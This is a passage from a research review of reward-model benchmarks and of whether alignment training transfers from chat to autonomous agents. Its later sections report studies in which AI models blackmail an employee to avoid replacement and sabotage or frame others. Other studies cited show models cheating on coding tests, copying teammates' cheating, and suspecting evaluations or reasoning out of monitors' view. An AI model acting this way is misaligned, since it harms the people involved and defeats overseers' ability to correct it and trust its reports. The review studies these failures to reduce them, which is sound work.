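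These numbers imply 220 to 400 times fewer labels. The 10,000-fold figure in the title is the largest reduction in Google's production systems. The experiment replaced crowdworkers with experts and also changed which examples they labelled, so it doesn't show how much either change achieved alone. The model is a classifier, which only has to sort existing advertisements according to a policy. An assistant has to write new responses to almost any request, so a few hundred labels near one boundary would cover much less of what it needs to learn.

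## Tests on new subjects, languages and response styles

Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy on comparisons held back from its training set. These have the same kinds of prompts, responses and annotators as the training data, so a high score doesn't show how accurate the model would be if any of those changed. Separate tests can change them one at a time.

| What changes | Example | What passing shows |
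|---|---|---|
| The prompts, but not their source | Unseen prompts from the same dataset | The model has not just memorised its training pairs |
| The model that writes the responses | Pairs from a newer policy | The scores don't depend on one model's habits |
| The subject | Training on Reddit posts, testing on news | Some of what the model learned applies beyond one subject |
| The language | Training on English, testing on Spanish | The model's idea of quality is not tied to English wording |
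| The wording, but not which response is better | Quotation marks around every response | The verdict doesn't rest on that surface feature |

A model that passes one test may fail another. Nie and colleagues' September reward model, for example, did well on its own batch of conversations but much worse on the next month's. Developers can test policies in much the same way, using win rates instead of accuracy.

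### How reward-model benchmarks work

A reward-model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and responses whose correct ranking is known. The original RewardBench used pairs, so guessing scored 50%. For most prompts, *RewardBench 2* has one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the reward model must give the correct one the highest score, so guessing scores 25%. A reward model that scores the correct response above each incorrect one 80% of the time would pass only 51% of these prompts if the three comparisons were independent.

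The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six categories: factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and ties. About 70% are previously unreleased questions that people asked chatbots. The method for finding the correct response depends on the category. Two language models had to agree on which factual answers were accurate, small programs checked instructions such as avoiding the letter "u", and the researchers checked every maths and safety example by hand.

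The ties category has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones.

The final score gives all six categories equal weight, although the precise instructions category has only 160 prompts. If a reward model gets 40% of those right, its score in that category has a standard error of about 3.9 points. The responses come from 20 models, partly because reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the model they were built on.

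### Do benchmark scores predict better policies?

Reward models' benchmark scores do predict how well they perform in best-of-$N$ sampling. *RewardBench 2* had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses on seven standard tests, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' benchmark scores. A fairly weak model wrote the responses, because stronger models gave too many correct answers for the choice to matter. The correlation might therefore be lower for a strong policy.

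For reinforcement learning, the benchmark is mostly useful for identifying bad reward models. The table groups the 17 reward models used for the Tulu 3 results, where the policy started with a score of 54.1.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with matching prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three poor ones built on Tulu | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
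| Two built on Tulu, with different prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built on Llama Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

Of the nine reward models in the first row, the one with the second-lowest benchmark score led to the best policy. The three built on Llama Instruct hardly helped in PPO training, although they were the best at picking responses.

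*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse trained policies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports a much closer link between its own scores and the quality of trained policies.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, used 13 reward models to train four policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They measured accuracy on the policy's training prompts, using the same gold model that scored the policy, so a change of subject or annotator cannot explain the weak correlation.

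Their explanation is that some ranking errors do no harm and others help. Suppose a policy writes an excellent response (reward 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre one (reward 0.8) 40% of the time, and bad ones (reward −1) otherwise. The average reward is −0.26. In the simplified policy they analyse, training pushes each response's probability up or down in proportion to that probability times the response's reward minus the average. The push is 0.42 for the mediocre response and 0.013 for the excellent one, so the policy settles on the mediocre response and may stay there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 is less accurate, but it leads the policy to the excellent response sooner.

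Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of score differences. Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in four preference datasets. In 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and model, the reward model kept at least 90% of its original accuracy, but its predicted preference probabilities moved towards 50%. If people prefer a response 90% of the time, reversing 30% of the labels reduces this to 66%, and the reward gap that fits the labels shrinks from 2.2 to 0.66. The ranking and accuracy stay the same, but training with the same KL penalty changes the policy much less.

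### From one subject to another

In an early study of transfer between subjects, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. The reward model's accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 71.6%, even though annotators agree with each other less about news summaries. RLHF produced better summaries than supervised training for both Reddit posts and news, but performance dropped by about the same amount on news with both methods. In a separate experiment on following instructions, RLHF generalised better than supervised training to unfamiliar requests with several steps.

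*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) repeated the Reddit-to-news test with newer models and more training methods. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5 nano compared each summary with a human-written one.

| Training on Reddit data | Win rate on Reddit | Win rate on news | Gain on Reddit, in points | Gain on news, in points |
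|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | – | – |
| Supervised only | 59.6% | 36.1% | 14.6 | 20.1 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 44.9 | 42.1 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 17.6 | 42.8 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −0.7 | 43.7 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO specialises too much in its training subject, citing a win rate 32 points lower on news than on Reddit. But the untrained model already had a gap of 29 points, and DPO did about as well on news as GRPO and PPO. For this model, the large gap mainly reflects DPO's much better results on Reddit. The evidence that DPO specialises too much is stronger for OLMo 3 7B, where DPO on Reddit preferences gained 46 points on Reddit and only 28 on news, even after supervised training on both subjects.

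Data on the new subject helped more than the choice of training method. The researchers had a larger model write news summaries and treated each as preferable to the original human-written one. Supervised training and DPO on these pairs raised Llama's win rate on news to 78.5%. The same procedure with Reddit posts reached 62.9%, so about three-quarters of the improvement over ordinary Reddit data came from using news.

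The other two tests were harder to interpret. Models trained on engineering questions seemed to do equally well on cooking questions, but their win rates fell by three to four points when the judge was told to penalise answers written in a style that didn't suit cooks. One such answer explained the vegetables under a roast turkey mainly as a way to soak up fat and prevent fires.

In the safety experiments, the researchers trained models on cybercrime requests and tested them on violent ones. With GRPO, Llama's share of safe responses rose by only 5.5 percentage points on cybercrime and 6.6 on violence, so there was little improvement to transfer. OLMo improved more with KTO, a method that uses responses labelled individually as good or bad. Its share of safe responses rose from 36% to 75% on cybercrime and from 48% to 76% on violence.

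### The loss of variety

Win rates can hide a loss of variety. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of the same post and found that those from RLHF were much more alike in wording and meaning than those from supervised training. Raising the KL penalty lowered quality and reduced variety further.

Later work places much of the loss earlier in training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much responses differed in meaning at each stage of training Olmo 3. The version trained to reason step by step lost 62% of the original model's variety during supervised training, which used examples from only two teacher models, and another 4% during DPO. The ordinary chat version, whose supervised training used more varied sources, lost 38% during that stage and another 23% during DPO. Both ended with little more than a third of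 the original variety.

Some of that loss is desirable, because the model gives fewer different wrong answers. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one set of coding problems and 83% on a test of precise instructions.

The pairs that worked so well for news summaries also sharply reduced their variety. About 10% of the summaries followed one template, opening with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% after training on Reddit preferences. The larger model that wrote the preferred summaries used the template equally often. The judge did not penalise the repetition because it read each summary separately.

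### From one language to another

A developer could avoid collecting comparisons in every language if a reward model trained in one language worked in others. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) reports that it often does. The researchers used a reward model from one language to improve a policy in another, by reinforcement learning and by picking the best of several responses. The policies improved consistently on summaries and open-ended dialogue, sometimes more than they did with a reward model trained in the target language. The approach also helped when there were no example responses in the target language for supervised training.

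This saves labels only for preferences the two languages share. Amazon's preference for conversational Hindi over formal vocabulary, for example, would be hard to learn from English comparisons.

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024), researchers translated 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write four responses to each, and used reward models to choose the best and worst for DPO. This design tests the whole process from reward model to policy, but translated prompts keep the topics and assumptions of the original users, so good results would not show that the policy handles the questions that speakers of the new language ask.

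### Length, formatting and other shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in training but does not make a response better. To test for one, a developer can change the feature without changing the content. For example, if padding the worse response makes a reward model prefer it, the model is rewarding length.

*reWordBench* (2025) applies this idea to the original RewardBench, with changes that should not affect which response ranks higher. It uses 28 kinds of change, according to *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025). One puts quotation marks around the prompt and responses, another turns the text into speech and back, and a third adds the comment "# bad" after each line of the better code. Some leading reward models fell well below 50% accuracy on the changed text, meaning they preferred the worse response more often than not. Some changes can make a response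 worse, however, since speech recognition can introduce errors and a reader might reasonably dislike code with "# bad" after every line. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the drop in accuracy on one difficult part of the benchmark, and also helped with other kinds of change.

A judge can also rank responses correctly by relying on a shortcut. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. In one example, the reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to someone upset about a failed presentation, but it does so because the reply uses bullet points.

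The reward models RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B scored 88.5 and 87.9 on *RewardBench 2*. When each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the reward rose steadily. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B also kept improving on separate tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. On the benchmark, the reasons were wrong in 37% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 20% of Qwen3-14B's.

Two reward models are too few to establish that bad reasons caused the collapse. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference reasons and decided whether other models' reasons matched them, which may explain why its error rate was only 1.7%. But a second experiment supports bad reasons as the cause. When Lai and colleagues also rewarded a 14-billion-parameter judge for giving the right reasons, its rate of wrong reasons fell from 29% to 15%, and the policies it trained improved.

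*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether reward models can detect subtle differences in content and whether their scoring is unaffected by differences in style. Higher benchmark scores were associated with larger gains from best-of-$N$ sampling on maths and code, but this result does not show whether they also predict better results from reinforcement learning.

### Small or selected datasets

A small or selected dataset could match a large random one on familiar prompts but do worse on unfamiliar ones. Selection might help by including rare cases, as in Das and colleagues' proof, or hurt by favouring pairs whose labels can be predicted from style. A fair test would be to train one model on each kind of dataset, match their scores on familiar prompts, and then compare them on new subjects, languages or wording. No published study appears to have done this with preference data.

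The closest evidence on dataset size comes from Karouzos and colleagues, who trained Llama on either all of their model-written news data or a tenth of it. They tested it on news and on Reddit posts, a type of text absent from this training data. ORPO combines supervised and preference training in one stage.

| Method | News, all data | News, a tenth | Reddit, all data | Reddit, a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
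| Supervised only | 83.4% | 83.7% | 95.7% | 92.8% |
| DPO | 78.5% | 77.1% | 95.8% | 96.3% |
| KTO | 83.0% | 84.4% | 95.4% | 95.3% |
| ORPO | 82.4% | 82.6% | 96.8% | 92.3% |

The smaller dataset gave almost the same win rates on news. On Reddit, it lowered the win rate by 3 points with supervised training and 4.5 with ORPO, but made little difference with DPO or KTO. This is weak evidence that a small dataset can reduce performance in ways that tests on familiar prompts miss. Because the win rates are so close to 100%, the comparison could also understate differences between the datasets.

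Evidence on selection is even less direct. Shen and colleagues compared pairs of dissimilar responses with a random sample of the same size. The dissimilar pairs often helped a 350-million-parameter reward model and made little difference to larger ones, but they tested only on prompts from the same dataset. Melikidze and colleagues found that their best selection rules beat random selection on benchmarks unlike most of the training prompts. However, they did not first match the policies' scores on familiar prompts, so the selected data may simply have produced better policies overall.

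In maths training with checkable answers, *CircuitLens* (2026) found almost no relation between the reward a policy earned during training and its later test scores. The selection rule with the highest training reward, 0.775, did worse than random selection on problems from AIME, a maths competition. The rule with the lowest, 0.265, gave the best results on two other maths tests. Because the rules chose different problems, a high training reward may only mean that the problems were easy.

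## Tests of transfer from conversation to autonomous action

Tests on new subjects and languages only require a model to produce text. Many models now also work as agents, which read files, run code and send emails through software tools. Developers collected most of their comparisons in chat, and models that behaved well there have sometimes behaved badly as agents. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave models the fictional job of handling a company's email. Messages in the inbox showed that the company was about to replace the model and that an employee involved in the decision was having an affair. Models from every leading provider sometimes blackmailed the employee, at rates of up to 96%. The test, known as agentic misalignment, also has scenarios about leaking company secrets and endangering an employee's life.

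Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, point out that training a model in chat and deploying it as an agent assumes that good behaviour will carry over both to new situations and to new scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that feeds information to a model, carries out its commands and often gives it a memory.

They think the assumption about scaffolds is neglected and doubtful. In most preference data, an annotator compares two written replies to one short prompt. An agent receives a stream of messages and files, most of them irrelevant, and has to work out that a cheerful email about a software update means its own replacement. It acts through many small commands that may each look harmless, and the result of each command changes what it sees next. The scaffold may also prompt it to make plans, which changes how it reaches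 a decision.

Some evidence supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's doubts about transfer, though they call it preliminary. In one study they cite, models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried out the same requests when acting as agents. In another, standard RLHF made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. They also point out that training inside one scaffold may not be enough, because customers build their own.

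### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

Anthropic's Claude 4 models were among those that failed the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes: the safety training accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other abilities encouraged it, or the safety training left a gap. They now think the gap was mostly responsible, because nearly all of the safety data at the time were chats without tools.

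One hypothesis is that a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text when it faces a situation that safety training doesn't cover. For example, a prompt about an AI facing shutdown resembles the opening of a science fiction story, and AIs in such stories often behave badly. In one test of this idea, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged a rival's research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

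The researchers first tried training on situations like those in the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave in pursuit of its goal, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour on three honeypot tests, which cover blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

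| Additional training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypots, with responses that resist | about 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, with responses that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more honeypots | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Every response behind the 15% figure showed the right action in a situation very similar to the test, yet the model learned little from them. Using Anthropic's RLHF preference model to choose responses worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the preference model, like Claude, was poor at judging how an agent should behave in these situations. A developer therefore can't assume that an existing preference model will make up for gaps in its safety data.

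To get responses that reasoned about ethics, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt while Claude wrote them and removed it before training. The most effective instruction described an AI that opposes deception, objects openly to rules it finds unjust and leaves final decisions to humans. In an example written without the instruction, Claude weighs its goals at length and rules out sabotage in one sentence. In one written with it, Claude lists its obligations, calls the rule it faces unfair and looks for a proper way to object.

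### Three million tokens of advice

The most efficient dataset consists of conversations in which a user faces a difficult decision and Claude gives advice. For example, the head of cybersecurity for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude discusses the tradeoffs but recommends that operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators set the limit. The dataset contains no honeypots. In the honeypot tests, the AI itself faces the dilemma and has the means to act.

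Kutasov and colleagues generated these conversations from Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why:

1. They divide the constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. Claude invents a scenario in which a user needs help with a difficult problem that has fairly high stakes.
3. Claude drafts the prompt.
4. Claude reviews the draft and rewrites it, for example to remove background that a real user wouldn't give.
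5. Claude writes a response, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Claude rereads the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the response to fit it better.

The last step matters most. Without it, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, not much better than with no additional training. Leaving out step 4 instead gave a rate of 2%, within the margin of error of the full method's.

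The 3 million tokens of advice matched 85 million tokens of honeypots, a 28-fold reduction. But the honeypot responses did not go through the same rewriting, so the comparison mixes the benefit of switching to advice with the benefit of better responses. The ablation suggests the rewriting contributed a lot. The 28-fold figure also counts only training tokens, not the drafts Claude wrote and replaced.

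A broader automated audit provides stronger evidence for the advice data. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of models trained on either quantity of honeypots. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on honeypots and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Training on a test's own scenarios can therefore remove misbehaviour in the test while leaving much of it in other situations.

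Even superficial variety in the training prompts helped. Kutasov and colleagues took chat prompts used for reinforcement learning, added descriptions of tools the model never needed, and made the system prompts longer and more varied, but kept the users' requests the same. The model then improved somewhat faster on the honeypot tests.

### A model that writes its own dilemmas

*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple and Johns Hopkins University, tested whether a model could produce all of its own safety training using a model spec, which is other developers' name for a document like Anthropic's constitution. One model, Qwen 3.6 with 27 billion parameters, wrote the tasks, checked them, graded the responses and trained on the results.

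The model generated 935 seed scenarios from a short list of subjects and possible dangers. It developed each seed into pairs of prompts that differ in one important fact, such as whether an agent has permission for its next action. The correct behaviour differs within each pair, so the model can't succeed by always refusing. It also wrote a checklist for grading responses to each prompt.

The researchers used a pair only after it passed several checks. A sample good response had to satisfy the checklist, sample bad responses had to fail it, and both the checklist and the good response had to agree with the model spec. The model also attempted both prompts, and at least one attempt had to fail. Like active selection, this last check avoids training on tasks the model already handles. The model revised any pair that failed a check. Without this checking and revision, the misbehaviour rate after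 reinforcement learning was 20.3% instead of 9.0%.

Eight attempts per seed, which Zhang and colleagues call rollouts, produced 14,274 prompts. For supervised training, the model wrote 16 responses to each prompt with the model spec in view. The researchers kept the response with the best checklist score among those that fully complied with the spec, then trained the model to produce it without seeing the spec. For reinforcement learning, they used the reward

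$$R=R_{\text{checklist}}\times R_{\text{spec}}$$

where each factor is the proportion of items or sections that the response satisfies. A response that meets four of five checklist items and six of eight sections of the spec gets 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Both factors were necessary. With the spec alone, the model carried out harmful requests more fully than before training, and with the checklist alone it hardly improved on agentic misalignment.

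All the training conversations had a single turn and no tools. The table shows the supervised version's scores on three tests as the number of rollouts per seed increased. AgentHarm measures how far an agent carries out harmful requests, and InstrumentalEval measures how often a model pursues goals such as evading shutdown. Lower scores are better on all three tests.

| Rollouts per seed | Agentic misalignment | AgentHarm | InstrumentalEval |
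|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 79.1 | 22.6 | 56.6 |
| 1 | 9.8 | 16.0 | 18.4 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 16.3 | 17.1 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 17.1 |
| 8 | 3.8 | 14.8 | 19.7 |

One rollout per seed, or about 1,800 prompts, gave most of the improvement, and using more than two added little. The model's score on harmless agentic tasks stayed at about 77 with the full dataset, so it had not just become less willing to act. The experiment used the same 935 seeds throughout, so it did not test whether more seeds would help. They might, because Hou and colleagues found that new maths questions help a reward model more than extra solutions to old ones.

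Zhang and colleagues also compared SIGMA with deliberative alignment, an earlier method that trains a model on its own reasoning about a spec. Deliberative alignment lowered agentic misalignment to 11.6 using 14,976 simpler prompts. SIGMA lowered it to 9.8 with about an eighth as many prompts, but it generated 16 candidate responses to each, or about 28,500 in total, compared with about 15,000 for deliberative alignment. Like many active selection methods, SIGMA reduced the number of prompts needed by generating more responses.

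SIGMA needs no human comparisons, but it would reinforce any flaws in the spec or in the model's interpretation of it. It is also much less effective if the model can't reason before acting. Turning reasoning off raised the trained model's agentic misalignment from 3.8 to 38.4, still well below the original model's 84.0 under the same condition.

### Explaining the reasons first

Examples of good behaviour rarely show why it is good. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that learns from chats to prefer cream cheese to Brie. The model might generalise this to a preference for affordable things, for American things, or only for cream cheese.

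The researchers wrote two model specs, one explaining the same cheese preferences by affordability and the other by American values. They trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on documents discussing one spec each, then trained both on the same chats about cheese. The documents determined what each copy learned from the chats. The first came to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

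Midtraining comes between a model's initial training on general text and its training as an assistant. Li and colleagues midtrained models on documents that taught a spec about self-preservation, which explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means. They then trained the models on single-turn conversations that followed the spec. The average rate of agentic misalignment fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, training on conversations with written reasoning resulted in rates of 48% and 14%, respectively. Training on the documents alone also did far worse than the combination.

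This shows transfer to a new format more clearly than transfer to a new subject. The conversations had no tools or long inboxes, but the spec dealt directly with the temptation in the test.

After midtraining, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer example conversations to reach a similar score. These ratios exclude the 41 million tokens of documents and come from one training run per setting. The advantage disappeared for Qwen3-32B when it had plenty of examples with written reasoning. Both versions then had misalignment rates near zero, so telling them apart would require a harder test.

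Li and colleagues also compared explaining the values behind a set of rules with adding more detailed rules. Both reduced misalignment, but explanations worked better against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. For Qwen2.5-32B, explanations reduced the rate of this failure from 20% to 2%, while extra rules reduced it to 12%. Zhang and colleagues found little overall difference between specs based on values and specs based on rules, but a spec that listed only the titles of its principles worked less well. The evidence that detailed specs help is clearer than the evidence that giving reasons works better than adding rules.

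### Rewarding good traits in ordinary conversations

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same kind of transfer occurs during large-scale reinforcement learning at OpenAI. They generated conversations that call for one of 15 traits, such as honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mixture. They trained a comparison model on the standard mixture alone, with the same amount of compute.

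The model trained on traits did better on 44 of 53 tests that the researchers had not used in training, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Its scores rose by a statistically significant amount on 30 tests and fell by a statistically significant amount on three. It also improved on a test that measured deception when using tools, although the added data did not specifically train good behaviour with tools.

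The clearest evidence of transfer comes from a model whose added conversations were all about health. It improved on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects. On coding tasks that can't be completed honestly, it still cheated most of the time, but it avoided cheating in 40.0% of cases, compared with 13.6% for the comparison model.

The number of tests matters because scores on different alignment tests are often only weakly correlated. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation was about 0.11. A better score on one test, such as a test for blackmail, is therefore weak evidence of better behaviour on another.

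Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the training. Prompts to adopt a harmful persona had less effect on their model than on the comparison model. Their model also kept more of its good behaviour after they trained it to give bad medical advice. However, the comparison model in the medical test had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning may explain some of the resistance.

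### A negative result at OpenAI

An earlier OpenAI experiment, described in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), found almost no transfer to agents. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 stories, news articles, lectures and other documents, or about 340 million tokens, in which an AI faces a choice and takes the aligned action. A second copy trained on documents in which the AI takes the misaligned action, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised training and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

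One model was trained on aligned documents, one on misaligned documents, and one on neither. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents' content, the three models scored in the expected order. On chat tests, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On agentic tests of scheming and of cheating at impossible coding tasks, the models' average scores did not differ significantly.

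On one chat benchmark of difficult tradeoffs about human wellbeing, the model trained on misaligned documents did better than the one trained on aligned documents. OpenAI's researchers have no good explanation, but suggest that reading about alignment failures might make such failures more salient to a model and help it learn good behaviour later, whether the AI in the document behaves well or badly.

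### Do the results conflict?

The experiments differ in their data, in the training that came afterwards and in their tests.

| Work | Added data | Training afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Documents about Claude's constitution, with stories | General chat examples | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% |
| Li and colleagues | Documents about a model spec | Conversations that follow the spec | Agentic misalignment fell to 5% and 7% |
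| OpenAI | Documents about AIs that make aligned choices | Reasoning training without safety data | No clear effect on agentic tests |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Conversations showing good traits, 5% of reinforcement learning | None | Better on 44 of 53 tests of many kinds |

The content of the documents is a more plausible explanation for the difference than the amount of data. The amount is unlikely to explain it because OpenAI used 340 million tokens, while Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehaviour significantly with only 14 million tokens of stories. Anthropic's documents discuss a particular character and its reasons, and some state directly that Claude is this character. OpenAI's documents describe a variety of fictional AIs, so a model could learn what those AIs do without learning anything about itself. Kutasov and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem with their own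 documents. After training, the model gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what it itself believes.

The later training also differed. Li and colleagues found that documents work best when followed by conversations that apply them, while OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Unrelated training may erase what a model learned from documents. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), the benefit of 3,000 documents about values disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples.

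Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But they used tasks that reward harmlessness, which would tend to reinforce the documents' effect, so their experiment doesn't show whether the benefits would last through OpenAI's long training on maths and code. Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but it changed other parts of training at the same time.

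All three studies of documents used scenarios from the agentic misalignment test, and their results on these scenarios agree. OpenAI included a version of the blackmail scenario among its chat tests, and the model trained on aligned documents did better on it than the other two models. Both OpenAI studies also included coding tasks that can't be completed honestly. In one, the documents had no clear effect on the agentic tests, which included these tasks. In the other, Jagadeesh and colleagues reduced cheating by rewarding good behaviour during reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

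The results conflict less than they first appear to. Training on documents seems to help models resist the temptations in the agentic misalignment test, and the two studies with conflicting results on cheating in coding tasks used different kinds of training. Combining Anthropic's documents with OpenAI's reasoning training, then running both companies' tests, would show which differences affect the results.

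### Models that suspect a test

A low rate of misbehaviour in a test is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in tests of frontier models, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

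Suppose a model suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 runs and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in half of the other 40. The measured rate of misbehaviour is 2%, but the rate in real use could be as high as 50% if the model never suspects a test there. A model's considering that it might be in a test doesn't prove that it behaves differently as a result, but a score near zero can't rule this out. Training on documents or dilemmas about alignment could also make a model better at recognising such tests. Zhang and colleagues leave the effect of this awareness to future work, and OpenAI's researchers say later studies should control for it.

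Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios. Qwen 3.6, however, came out in 2026, the year after the scenarios were published, so its training data may include descriptions of them.

Researchers usually detect suspicion by reading a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore wants to inspect models' internal activity directly.

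### Agents that copy each other

Most of these tests also examine one agent at a time. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems and checked their code with several tests, including a faulty one. An agent could honestly report the fault or submit correct code that failed the faulty test. Writing code to pass that test counted as cheating, and the instructions forbade it.

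When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of each other's work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received the same sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. A safety test that left out this sentence would have made the model look much more honest.

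Agents then copied each other's cheating. Of the agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing the system accept a teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Good behaviour that transfers from chat to an agent working alone could therefore still fail in a team, and the agentic misalignment test would not detect this.

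In the same December 2026 update, Lindsey judges that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is the assessment of a researcher with access to Anthropic's models, not the result of a controlled experiment. It is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their datasets against the same few honeypot tests and describe the ones that worked best. Their results therefore probably look better than those of a typical attempt would.
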